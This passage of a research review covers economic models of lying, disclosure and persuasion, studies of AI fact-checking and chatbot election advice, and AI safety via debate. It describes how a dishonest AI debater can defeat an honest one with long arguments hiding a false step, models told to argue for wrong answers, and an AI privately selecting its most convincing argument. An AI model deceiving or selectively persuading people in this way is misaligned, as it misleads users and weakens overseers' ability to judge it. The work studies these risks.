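She could also palter by saying, "Since we introduced our policy, crime has fallen by 20 per cent." This might gain her only 5 thousand votes, since some listeners will notice that she hasn't quite said the policy caused the fall. But she loses only 4 thousand if exposed, because she can reply that every word was true. Paltering therefore gains her votes on average until q, the chance of exposure, reaches 5/9, or about 0.56. If better checking raises q from 0.1 to 0.3, she switches from lying to paltering. She would switch at about 0.12,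 well before lying starts to lose her votes on average, because above that point paltering gains her more. The politicians in the experiment by Mattozzi and colleagues likewise gave up incorrect statements without making more correct ones.

The result depends on the size of c relative to g. A proven lie loses the speaker four times as many votes as an undetected one gains, while a proven palter loses her fewer than an undetected one gains. If voters came to resent a proven palter enough that it lost her 20 thousand votes, it would stop being worthwhile at 0.2, just like the lie. A checker that flags misleading truths is therefore much more effective if listeners care about them.

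Greater ability can raise q by improving the checker, or lower it by helping the writer find wordings that are harder to expose. It has less direct influence on c, which depends mostly on what the speaker has to lose. A propagandist who runs a thousand invented accounts loses almost nothing when a platform deletes one of them. If c is zero, the speaker gains by lying unless exposure is certain. Deterrence works on ministers, companies and newspapers because they have reputations to protect, but an AI with no limits on volume can publish under disposable names.

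The inequality also assumes that exposure removes the whole gain. With real listeners it may not, because some never hear the correction and others forgive their own side. Suppose half the gain from the lie survives exposure, and forgiving supporters reduce the penalty for being caught to 4. The lie is then worth 10(1 − q) + (5 − 4)q, or 10 − 9q, which is still positive when exposure is certain, so even a perfect checker wouldn't deter this minister.

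### When silence gives bad news away

Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models lying that carries a penalty, an approach that falls between two older kinds of model. In one, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, as if exposure were certain and ruinous. In the other, they can lie without penalty.

Models in which the speaker cannot lie have a surprisingly hopeful result. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagines a seller with a box of 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may print it on the box, print "at least" some number, or leave the box blank, but may not print anything false. One might expect a seller with few apples to leave the box blank so that buyers assume it holds an average number.

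This doesn't work on buyers who think it through. Suppose every number of apples is equally likely and buyers first assume a blank box holds the average, 50. Every seller with more than 50 apples will then print the number to get a better price. The remaining blank boxes hold between 0 and 50, with an average of 25, so sellers with more than 25 print their numbers too. The average among blank boxes falls to 12.5, and so on until buyers treat a blank box as empty. Likewise, "at least six apples" means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Economists call this unravelling. The seller ends up disclosing everything, even if no law requires it and there is no competitor.

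Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result for a salesman who can report or conceal each of several pieces of data about a product. The buyer responds with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything the salesman hides is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best reply is to hide nothing.

This happens only if the buyer can check the claim with little or no effort or expense. Grossman contrasts a diamond's weight, which a buyer can check, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no exact meaning. Sometimes a seller can offer a guarantee instead. A buyer can't easily examine how well a car is built, but anyone can see whether it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty against breakdowns. Grossman shows that a seller who offers less than a full warranty also reveals that his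 car is of poor quality, at least when buyers dislike risk and breakdowns depend only on the car's quality. The minister could similarly stake her job on next year's crime figures, though those depend on much besides her policy.

The buyer must also know that the seller has the information. Suppose there is an even chance that the minister's department tested the policy, and an even chance that any test would show the policy works. Suppose also that she publishes only good results. Out of 100 such ministers, 50 ran no test, 25 publish good results and 25 hide bad ones. A voter who hears nothing can't tell whether the minister ran no test or is hiding a bad result. The policy works in 25 of those 75 silent cases, so even an ideal reasoner gives it a one in three chance, while a minister who hid a bad result knows it doesn't work. Milgrom notes that his result assumes, in effect, that the buyer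 can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

AI could help with both conditions. It lets people check more claims, and it may find traces of a test that a department never published. It could also help with limited attention, which Milgrom studies in a second version of his model. There the salesman has N facts but the buyer can take in only k of them, so he reports the k most favourable. An ideal buyer isn't fooled, since she assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one, but she knows less than she could. If she can take in 3 facts out of 100, an assistant that reads all 100 for her would restore full disclosure. But if the salesman uses AI to generate 10,000 facts and the buyer's assistant can't keep up, his three best will look even better and she will learn less from them.

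Real listeners often trust silence too much. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, ran a simple game of this kind in the laboratory. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. How much they withheld closely followed how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about what they hadn't been told, unless they got repeated feedback. An assistant could supply some of that feedback by pointing out, for example, that the department usually publishes its successes. It would have to use judgement, though, because people also withhold information for other reasons. Someone who keeps their medical records private may simply want privacy.

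### Talk that costs nothing

Many statements can't be checked before the listener has to act, and some can never be checked. Economists call such statements "cheap talk" when lying also brings no penalty. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a biased expert can convey through cheap talk.

Suppose a police chief knows how many extra officers a city needs. The number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, and we write it as a fraction t of 1,000. The city council hears the chief's advice and hires a number y, on the same scale. It wants y to equal t, and its loss is the squared error, (y − t)². The chief wants somewhat more officers than the city needs, so his loss is (y − t − b)², where b is his bias. If b is 0.1, he wants 100 more officers than the city needs.

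The chief can't simply report t. If the council believed him exactly, he would add 100 to the true number. If the council subtracted 100 to allow for this, he would add 200, and so on. But he can still convey something if he speaks vaguely. Suppose he only ever says "few" or "many", where "few" means that t is below some dividing point x. On hearing "few", the council's best guess is the middle of the lower range, x/2. On hearing "many", it is the middle of the upper range, (1 + x)/2. The chief will use the words honestly only if, when t is exactly x, he doesn't mind which he says. His preferred number, x + b, must then lie halfway between the council's two responses:

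x + b = ½[x/2 + (1 + x)/2]

which gives x = ½ − 2b. With b at 0.1, the dividing point is 0.3. The council hires 150 officers if it hears "few" and 650 if it hears "many". A chief whose city needs 300 would like 400, which is equally far from both. If his city needs 200 he would like 300, which is closer to 150, so he truthfully says "few".

The chief can use more messages when his bias is smaller. The same balancing at each dividing point makes every range 4b longer than the one below it, and N such ranges fit between 0 and 1 only if

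2N(N − 1)b < 1

The chief can usefully have at most N messages, where N is the largest whole number that satisfies this condition. With b at 0.1, N = 2 gives 0.4, which is less than 1, but N = 3 gives 1.2, so the limit is two messages. With b at 0.01, the limit is seven. Once b reaches 0.25, even two messages are too many, and nothing the chief says conveys any information.

Only the conflict of interest, b, matters in this inequality. The chief already knows the exact answer and the council already reasons perfectly, so making either of them more intelligent changes nothing. If an AI adviser's aims differ from its user's, perhaps because its owner earns money from certain recommendations, the same limit applies to any advice the user can't check. Greater capability does help if it makes the advice checkable, because the model covers only claims the listener can't check.

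The chief also loses from this. With two messages, the typical gap between the number of officers he wants and the number the council hires is about 200 (the square root of the average squared gap). If he could not lie, the council would hire exactly as many officers as the city needs, which is always only 100 fewer than he wants. A biased speaker can therefore have good reason to want outside checks on what he says.

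The model assumes that the listener knows b, but real listeners often don't. If the council wrongly thinks the chief has no bias, he can add 100 to every request and get what he wants, except where the true number is already close to 1,000. The council is left with false beliefs about what the city needs. The opposite mistake also does harm. If the chief is honest but the council thinks his bias is 0.25 or more, it ignores him. An honest AI could be ignored in the same way if nobody can verify its honesty, and making it smarter wouldn't help.

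### Persuading an ideal judge

So far the speaker has had to work with the facts as they are. A speaker who decides which facts get collected has more power, even if he must then report them honestly. The main example in *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) has a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks a defendant is at least as likely to be guilty as innocent. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, and must by law report the full result.

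If the prosecutor investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because any given defendant is probably innocent. If he investigates perfectly, she convicts the 30 defendants in 100 who are guilty. He can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation that flags all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works, so she gives each flagged defendant a 50 per cent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts all 60, although she knows that only 30 are guilty.

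The judge gains nothing from the prosecutor's investigation. Without it, she would have acquitted everyone and been right in 70 cases out of 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 defendants and correctly acquits 40, so she is still right in 70. The other 30 defendants are innocent and go to prison because the prosecutor chose not to run a better test. Nobody has deceived the judge, because half of the flagged defendants really are guilty.

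Kamenica and Gentzkow think the requirement to report honestly is realistic in several settings. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the defence, and researchers who want a leading medical journal to consider a clinical trial must register it before enrolling patients. Tobacco companies that commission outside studies of smoking may find the results hard to suppress, but they can limit how precise the studies are.

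The example also shows the limit on persuading an ideal listener. Let p be the probability she starts with and T the probability at which she acts. Her belief after hearing the evidence must on average equal p, because if she could predict which way the evidence would change her belief, she should already have changed it. Suppose the speaker gets her to act in a share s of cases. Her belief in those cases is at least T, so sT can't be more than p, which means s is at most p/T. For the judge this is 0.3/0.5, or 60 per cent. If she convicted only when at least 90 per cent sure, the prosecutor could get at most 33 convictions per 100 defendants, and only about three of those convicted would be innocent.

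Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication benefits the speaker more, so this limit holds however capable the speaker is, as long as he can't also pay or threaten the listener. Suppose a listener hears 10,000 claims and knows that 1 per cent of them are true. She acts on a claim if she thinks it is at least 50 per cent likely to be true. Even a superintelligent speaker could get her to act on at most 200 claims, the 100 true ones and 100 of the 9,900 false ones. He could therefore persuade her of a given false claim only about 1 per cent of the time.

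I find this the most reassuring result among these models, but it depends heavily on the listener knowing how the speaker chose the evidence. Suppose the judge wrongly thinks that the investigation flags only one innocent defendant in ten. She would then put the probability that a flagged defendant is guilty at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or 81 per cent. The prosecutor could flag all 100 defendants, and the judge would convict every one if she considered each case separately and didn't notice the pattern. An AI could do something similar by trying thousands of arguments in private and showing a reader only the most convincing one. An ideal reader would allow for this selection, but a real one may think the AI just gave the argument that came to mind.

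People can behave much as the theory predicts when the rules are clear. *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment*, a laboratory study by Wu and Ye, found that in a game with stated rules, single senders used noisy evidence to steer receivers, who followed their suggestions. But voters seldom know how a campaign chose its message.

### When speakers compete

A defence lawyer who can also order investigations undermines the prosecutor's strategy. Of the 60 flagged defendants, 30 are guilty. The defence could add a test that proves the guilt of one of them. Only 29 of the remaining 59 are guilty, slightly under half, so the judge acquits them all and convictions fall from 60 to 1. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears one more innocent person. That leaves 58, exactly half of them guilty, and the judge convicts them again. Each side can keep gaining by revealing a little more,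 until the judge knows who is guilty and convicts only those 30 people.

This outcome depends on the lawyers having opposite aims and each being able to investigate everything. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, show that competition can also leave people knowing less. In their example, two drug companies each sell a drug that has a 20 per cent chance of working well for any given patient. Half the patients always buy whichever drug seems better. The other half buy a drug only if they think it is more than 50 per cent likely to work well. Each company can either reveal how well its own drug works for each patient or reveal nothing.

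If neither company reveals anything, the cautious patients stay away and each company sells to 25 per cent of all patients. If both reveal everything, each sells to 34 per cent. But if only one reveals, it sells to just 20 per cent, because patients for whom its drug works badly go to its rival, which sells to 40 per cent. So each company does better by staying silent whatever the other does, and patients learn nothing. If the two companies could make an agreement, they would reveal everything.

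The companies would behave differently if each could test the other's drug, since each would gladly publish its rival's failures. Gentzkow and Kamenica generalise this into a condition that each speaker, whatever the others do, can produce on its own any more informative outcome that all the speakers could produce together. If this holds, competition can't leave listeners less informed than collusion would, whatever the speakers want. Rival fact-checkers with access to the same public records come close to meeting the condition. An AI company doesn't if only it can test its unreleased model, so it is closer to the position of the drug companies.

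Competition may work better when listeners choose whom to listen to. In *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), speakers commit to what they will reveal, and the listener then picks one of them. If the speakers are even slightly unsure of each other's preferences, the listener gets the entire benefit of the information. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models speakers who each promote their own proposal. They disclose more as their number grows, and approach full disclosure when there are very many. A market with dozens of AI advisers might therefore serve users better than one with two. Wu and Ye also tested competition in the laboratory, where two speakers who revealed information publicly, one after the other, together revealed more than a single speaker did.

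These results don't help if all the speakers want to hide the same thing. Gentzkow and Kamenica cite an earlier finding that speakers reveal everything checkable if, whatever the truth is, at least one of them wants it known. But every company that sells chatbots gains when people use chatbots more, so perhaps none of them is keen to show that its users would be better off using chatbots less. Facts can also stay hidden when gathering evidence is expensive, because each speaker may leave the work to the others. And when speakers take turns, one may keep quiet about a helpful fact for fear of provoking a rival into revealing something worse.

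Some researchers hope to use the defence lawyer's incentive by having two AIs debate in front of a human judge. The theory partly supports this, but it assumes that the listener can take in everything, so that no speaker can drown out another. Real listeners have limited time. Suppose a voter has time to read ten messages about crime, and ten useful ones exist. If one side adds 990 empty messages and she picks ten at random, she has only about a one in ten chance of reading even one useful message. A speaker can do much the same in a single conversation by making claims faster than the listener can check them. An assistant could read all thousand messages for her, but its summary would also be cheap talk unless she could check it.

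## Whether AI helps people recognise falsehoods

Unlike economists' models, which assume ideal listeners, experiments have measured whether real people's beliefs become more accurate after they argue with a chatbot, read its fact-checks or take its advice. Thousands of people have taken part.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The best-known success is an experiment reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand. They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory, and asked each to describe it and the evidence they found convincing. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to talk some of them out of it over three rounds of written conversation, while a comparison group chatted with the model about something unrelated. Among those who discussed their theory, average belief in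 it fell by about 20 per cent and hadn't recovered two months later.

A 20 per cent fall takes someone from 80 to 64 on a scale of 0 to 100, so most participants still leaned towards their theory, though about one in four dropped below the midpoint. This is a large effect for a conversation of under ten minutes, especially as many psychologists had thought that such beliefs meet emotional needs and hardly respond to evidence.

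Later experiments suggest that the evidence changed people's minds. In *Just the facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions, and the effect disappeared when the model had to argue without facts. Esther Boissin and colleagues (2025) told some participants that they were talking to a human expert, and the conversations worked about as well, so people weren't simply deferring to a machine. The model's advantage seems to be that it can answer whatever a believer brings up. Someone who doubts the official account of the Twin Towers' collapse, for example, may have read for years about the melting point of steel, and few of his friends could reply in detail.

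This supports the idea that false beliefs survive partly because refuting them takes so much work. But the researchers told the model to argue against theories that were nearly all false, so it could usually follow its instructions by arguing for what was true. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2 per cent of a sample of its claims as true. Researchers have since had models argue for conspiracy theories too.

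### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Users of the social network X ask AI to check claims on their own initiative. They reply to a post by tagging Grok, the platform's chatbot, with a question such as "is this true?", and Grok answers in public. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Rand, Thomas Renault and Mohsen Mosleh counted 1.67 million English-language requests of this kind to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search engine, between February and September 2025. They also compared the answers on a sample of 100 posts with the ratings of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the humans 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent, while the humans agreed with each other 64 per cent of the time.

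The gap has since narrowed. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that a newer version of that paper covers 188 posts, and that Grok agreed with a professional on 57.9 per cent of them, against 59.3 per cent between professionals. Grok did about as well as a fact-checker, but that is a low standard, because professionals gave different ratings on about two posts in five. Their disagreement also makes a better checker hard to recognise, since even a perfect one couldn't score anywhere near 100 per cent on this test.

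X offers an early look at Shulman's idea of rival checkers, since people who ask Grok are much more likely to be Republicans and people who ask Perplexity are more likely to be Democrats. On posts that both had rated, the two gave the same rating 52.6 per cent of the time, so a voter who consulted both would often still not know whether a claim was true. On 13.6 per cent of these posts, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false.

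AI fact-checks seem to help the people who read them. Renault, Mosleh and Rand showed them to Americans in a survey experiment with 1,592 participants. The participants' beliefs became more accurate by about as much as in studies of professional fact-checks. When participants knew that a check came from Grok, their response depended on their party, but this didn't happen with Perplexity. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) describes three experiments with 3,978 people, some of whom read checks labelled as AI-assisted. Those checks still helped readers tell true from false.

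Grok's main strength is speed. Wack and Warren collected questions that users asked Grok about posts on X in January and February 2026, and compared its answers with Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections and rate each other's. Grok typically answered in 59 seconds. When X displayed a note on the same post, the note typically appeared more than seven hours after the first question to Grok. X displayed notes on only 3.3 per cent of the 29,294 posts in the main sample.

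But a displayed Community Note reaches everyone who sees the post, while Grok's reply mostly reaches the person who asked. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from the spring of 2025 and found that the replies usually had small audiences. Grok's replies may also be displacing Community Notes. In a working paper described by Indicator, a publication about online deception, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected how Community Notes would have developed if Grok had never launched. In the three months after the launch, volunteers wrote and rated fewer notes than projected. Some other change on X that spring could explain the shortfall, but if people write fewer notes because Grok has already answered them, fewer bystanders will see a correction.

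Most of Grok's answers also give the user little to check. Wack and Warren found that 30.4 per cent named a source or gave a link, and 59.8 per cent mentioned only unspecified reports or searches. The rest offered no support, which makes them close to the cheap talk in the economists' models.

Wack and Warren's main finding is that people seem to doubt true claims as well as false ones. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok rated either true or false, it rated 51.4 per cent true. These are Grok's own verdicts, but Perplexity's model gave the same verdict on about four in five posts in a sample. A checker that only identified falsehoods would therefore answer about half of what people ask. Human fact-checkers seldom confirm that a claim is true. Across 39 organisations, 8 per cent of published verdicts were "true", and X's rules don't allow it to display notes saying that a post is accurate.

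### Fact-checks that made readers worse

An earlier experiment shows how much harm a fact-checker can do if it is good at spotting false claims but bad at confirming true ones. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested whether fact-checks by an early version of ChatGPT helped people judge political headlines. The 2,159 participants saw 40 headlines. Some saw no fact-checks, some saw ChatGPT's, some could choose whether to see ChatGPT's, and others saw checks written by people. The researchers measured discernment, or how much more people believe true headlines than false ones.

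ChatGPT correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, yet its checks didn't significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones, whereas human checks did. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline false, people believed the headline less. Surprisingly, when its verdict on a false headline was "unsure", people believed the headline more. Perhaps they assumed that an AI would have recognised a false headline, and so took "unsure" as partial support. People who chose to look at the checks were also more likely to believe false headlines, although they may have differed from the others to begin with.

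This result seems to conflict with the benefits that Renault, Mosleh and Rand found two years later. The most likely explanation is that the AI checkers had improved. The early version of ChatGPT relied on its training data, which is a poor source for checking recent news, while Grok and Perplexity can search the web.

Web search has limits, however. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from four developers on more than 6,000 claims that the American organisation PolitiFact had already rated. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", so the models had to distinguish half-truths from mostly true statements. Without outside help, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect, according to *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can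 Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center. Random guessing would score no more than about 0.17. The models still performed poorly with extra reasoning and web search, but they did much better when the researchers supplied well-chosen evidence.

Today's best models are stronger than the ones in that study and would probably score higher. Evidence will probably remain important even as scores improve, because a model can't establish new facts by reasoning alone. If the evidence comes from professional fact-checkers, the AI is largely passing on their findings. It would be useful to do this quickly and for a great many readers, but someone would still have to check the facts first.

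Chatbots have so far been unreliable at identifying falsehoods in breaking news. In June 2025, Grok gave inaccurate and contradictory answers about the war between Israel and Iran, according to a study covered in *Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran war* (Chopra, 2025). In February 2026, the British charity Full Fact began putting neutral questions to Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT just before it published its own fact-checks. Some of the models said that footage came from Iran or Israel when it didn't, accepted AI-generated political banners as real, and called a fake council poster official. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35 per cent of its tests, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. NewsGuard builds its tests around falsehoods already in circulation, so these figures are a poor guide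 to accuracy on ordinary questions. But they suggest that a year of general progress in AI didn't by itself make chatbots more accurate about disputed news.

### Advisers that are always wrong

If a checker is sometimes wrong, its users need to notice and rely on it less. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes four experiments that tested whether people do this. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and on average got about half of them right. One question asked whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

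The adviser was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to say false things. On the first four questions, it argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how often people switched to its answer. In some groups, people learned the correct answer after each conversation.

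| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the correct answers? | Adviser always right before | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | One the participant had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant had confidently got right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
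| 4 | One the participant was confident about | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

The first experiment, with 123 students, shows that people learn from feedback, though slowly. After watching the adviser get four answers in a row wrong, 61 per cent still accepted its fifth. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 per cent would have switched anyway because they were close to guessing. In the second experiment, 128 different students got no feedback, and the adviser's record made no difference.

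The third experiment made persuasion harder. For each of 420 students, the researchers picked the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and had the adviser argue for the wrong answer. Without feedback, the adviser that had been wrong every time persuaded 48 per cent of students to give up the correct answer, and the one that had been right every time persuaded 38 per cent. Four conversations full of false arguments hadn't made these students more wary. The difference between the two advisers could easily be chance, so it doesn't mean that people prefer bad advisers.

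Much of the advisers' influence came from conversation. In the third experiment, some students saw only a one-line message stating the adviser's answer, and 17 per cent of them adopted it on the last question, compared with 42 per cent of those who had a conversation. In the fourth experiment, with paid adults recruited online, the advisers were either other participants or GPT-5. People ended up with the AI's assigned answer 83 per cent of the time and the human's 65 per cent. A perfect record also increased the AI's influence far more than the human advisers', perhaps because the humans often couldn't explain why their correct answers were correct.

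AI was sometimes more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Jones and colleagues pooled 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record couldn't distort the comparison. It persuaded participants 81 per cent of the time when arguing for the true answer and 71 per cent when arguing for a false one. Nearly all of this gap came from confident people. The gap was about 1 percentage point among participants who were 50 per cent confident in their first answer and about 17 points among those who were 90 per cent confident.

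Confidence mainly made people harder to persuade when they were right. As participants' confidence rose from 50 to 90 per cent, the AI's estimated chance of talking them out of a correct answer fell from 82 to 60 per cent, while its chance of talking them out of a wrong answer fell only from 83 to 77 per cent. This fits the conspiracy experiment, where an AI with good evidence shifted the beliefs of people who were confident and mistaken. The result is less encouraging for people who are unsure, and people mostly ask an AI about things they are unsure of. Confidence was also a poor guide to being right, as 45 per cent of the answers participants gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong.

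Human advisers showed a larger truth advantage than the AI in the same experiment. They persuaded people of 65 per cent of true answers and 33 per cent of false ones, compared with 78 and 63 per cent for the AI, though there were too few conversations to be sure that humans and the AI really differed. Humans were least successful, at 26 per cent, when arguing for a false answer that they had themselves rejected. Most people seem to lie badly, which gives their listeners some protection. It's unclear whether the AI did better with true answers because they were true or because it would have given them if asked neutrally. If the second explanation is right, a model that had learned a false belief in training might argue for it just as well as for a true one.

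Participants were poor at working out why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had met the always-wrong adviser thought it about as likely to have made mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. Knowing more physics didn't make people harder to mislead about physics, but people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to mislead. The AI tended to be more successful when its opening message included flattery, but the researchers didn't vary flattery deliberately, so they can't say it was the cause.

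Several features of these experiments probably inflated the numbers. Nobody earned anything for a correct answer, few people care about questions such as how smooth the Earth is, and the researchers measured beliefs straight after each conversation. The need for feedback seems to extend beyond these experiments, since Jin, Luca and Martin also found that people learned to distrust silence only when they repeatedly saw the outcome. Someone who follows a bad recipe finds out when they eat the food, but a voter who accepts a false account of why crime fell may never learn that it was false.

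### Chatbots as election advisers

Feedback on voting advice comes late, if at all. The technology site Digital Trends describes several audits in which researchers posed as voters. Before Scotland's 2026 election, the think tank Demos put 75 questions to five AI services and found factual errors in 34.1 per cent of the answers overall and 46.2 per cent of ChatGPT's. Some services gave the wrong election date or the wrong rules about who could vote, and some invented candidates and scandals. Almost half the answers gave no link or citation.

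In Hungary, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe wrote five fictional voter profiles, each based on the positions of one party contesting the national lists. It then repeatedly asked ChatGPT and Gemini whom each voter should support. Given a detailed profile matching Tisza, the main challenger to the governing Fidesz party, ChatGPT failed to recommend Tisza in 90 per cent of tests. When asked to score how well each party matched a voter, ChatGPT gave Tisza a score in only 2 per cent of its answers. It was much better at recognising voters whose views matched those of Fidesz. Across both chatbots, 96 per cent of answers included at least one party that wasn't on the ballot.

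The auditors found no sign that anyone had rigged the answers. Tisza rose to prominence only after 2024, so the models may have learned little about it. A similar gap seems to have skewed voting advice in Japan. Still, ChatGPT left out the opposition party about as thoroughly as if its owner had wanted to hide it, and a voter using it could not have told whether the omission was deliberate. Dutch regulators similarly found in 2025 that four chatbots directed voters to the same two of the country's many parties in 56 per cent of tests.

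Outsiders can also influence chatbots' answers. A BBC journalist spent about 20 minutes writing a blog post that falsely declared him the world's best hot-dog-eating technology reporter, and within a day ChatGPT and Gemini were repeating parts of it, while Claude didn't. Dustin Lloyd, a candidate in Missouri, influenced the answers honestly. Chatbots gave little information about his priorities until he put a page of questions and answers on his campaign website. Better reasoning might have helped a chatbot reject the hot-dog claim, but it couldn't have revealed Lloyd's priorities before he published them.

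Audits like these count errors in answers and don't measure what voters come to believe. Demos also chose its own questions, so its error rates may differ from those ordinary users encounter. Still, about half of American adults said in a 2026 Pew survey that they used chatbots. Just before the American midterm elections of November 2026, McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates.

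### Two AIs arguing before a judge

All these people heard from one AI at a time. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using two. The AIs argue opposite sides of a question, replying to each other in turn, and then a human judge decides who won. Training rewards each AI only for winning. The method is meant to work even when the AIs are much more capable than the judge and know far more.

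Suppose one AI argues that the minister's policy cut crime by 20 per cent, and the other says about 6 per cent. The first cites the fall in recorded offences. The second replies that crime fell by 15 per cent in similar cities without the policy. The first must now dispute that figure or explain why those cities aren't comparable. Either way, the argument has narrowed to something the judge can look up. Irving and colleagues expect honesty to win because lying should be harder than exposing a lie. An honest opponent only has to find one bad step in the liar's argument.

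Debate lets a judge settle questions that she could never work through herself. Suppose a claim rests on ten others, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for ten levels, with ten billion claims at the bottom. At each level, the opponent picks the claim it considers weakest and the debate follows only that one, so after ten steps the judge has one claim to check. If the opponent chooses well and that claim holds up, she can be fairly confident in the rest. With two ideal debaters, a judge who can check only short arguments could correctly answer any question in a class called PSPACE. Computer scientists believe this class is much larger than NP, the class of questions she could settle by checking a proof from a single AI.

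Irving and colleagues tested whether a debate between two AIs could help a judge identify handwritten digits. The judge was a program that could see only six pixels of an image, and without a debate it named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 per cent when two AIs that could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one.

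The theory assumes that the honest debater can find the bad step. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described what happens when it can't. A dishonest debater might present an argument with a thousand steps, knowing that one of them is false but not which one. The honest debater may be able to tell that the conclusion is wrong but not find the error. If it challenges a step at random, it has a one in a thousand chance of being right. To the judge, this looks just like a long, sound argument facing weak objections. Making both debaters more capable doesn't obviously help, because the dishonest one can build a longer argument.

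Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution in 2025, which they call prover-estimator debate. The second AI states how probable each step is instead of having to find the false one. If it gives each of the thousand steps a probability of 99.9 per cent, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37 per cent. It can therefore doubt the conclusion without knowing where the error is. But small changes to the estimates can make a large difference. At 99.99 per cent per step, the conclusion would be about 90 per cent likely. The proof that honesty wins therefore applies only to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on such small differences, and nobody knows how many important arguments are like that.

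Experiments with human judges have mostly used a reading test, in which debaters argue over the answer to a question about a long story that they can see and the judge can't. In a 2023 experiment by Julian Michael and colleagues with human debaters, judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing from a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as debaters, and human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help.

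Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive, and judges became more accurate after debates, in which an equally able opponent could reply. Jones and colleagues note that when a single adviser had no opponent, more skilful persuasion weakened the advantage of the truth and made the listener easier to mislead.

The reading test suits debate unusually well because the judge knows nothing about the story and the debaters can show her passages that a program has confirmed are in it. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had weaker models judge debates between stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, debate still did better than a single adviser. But where the judge could see everything the debaters could, as in mathematics, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

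When people argue about crime or vaccines, there is no single text for a program to check quotations against, and they already hold opinions. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) had AIs debate disputed claims about COVID-19 before judges who either accepted mainstream views of the pandemic or were sceptical of them. Both groups judged the claims more accurately after a debate than after hearing from one AI. The sceptics improved less, although they had more room to improve.

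## How well AI persuades, and whether accuracy matters

In a debate, each AI has an opponent looking for its mistakes, but a campaign that uses AI to win votes will normally send voters only the AI that argues for its own side. Early experiments suggested that an AI in this position persuades people about as well as a human does. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Results varied widely, though, and about three quarters of the variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Of the 12 comparisons, five used models from the GPT-3 family, which was already old when the search for studies ended in May 2025, and seven had people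 read a single message instead of holding a conversation. Larger experiments have since tested newer models in conversation, where AI has done better.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

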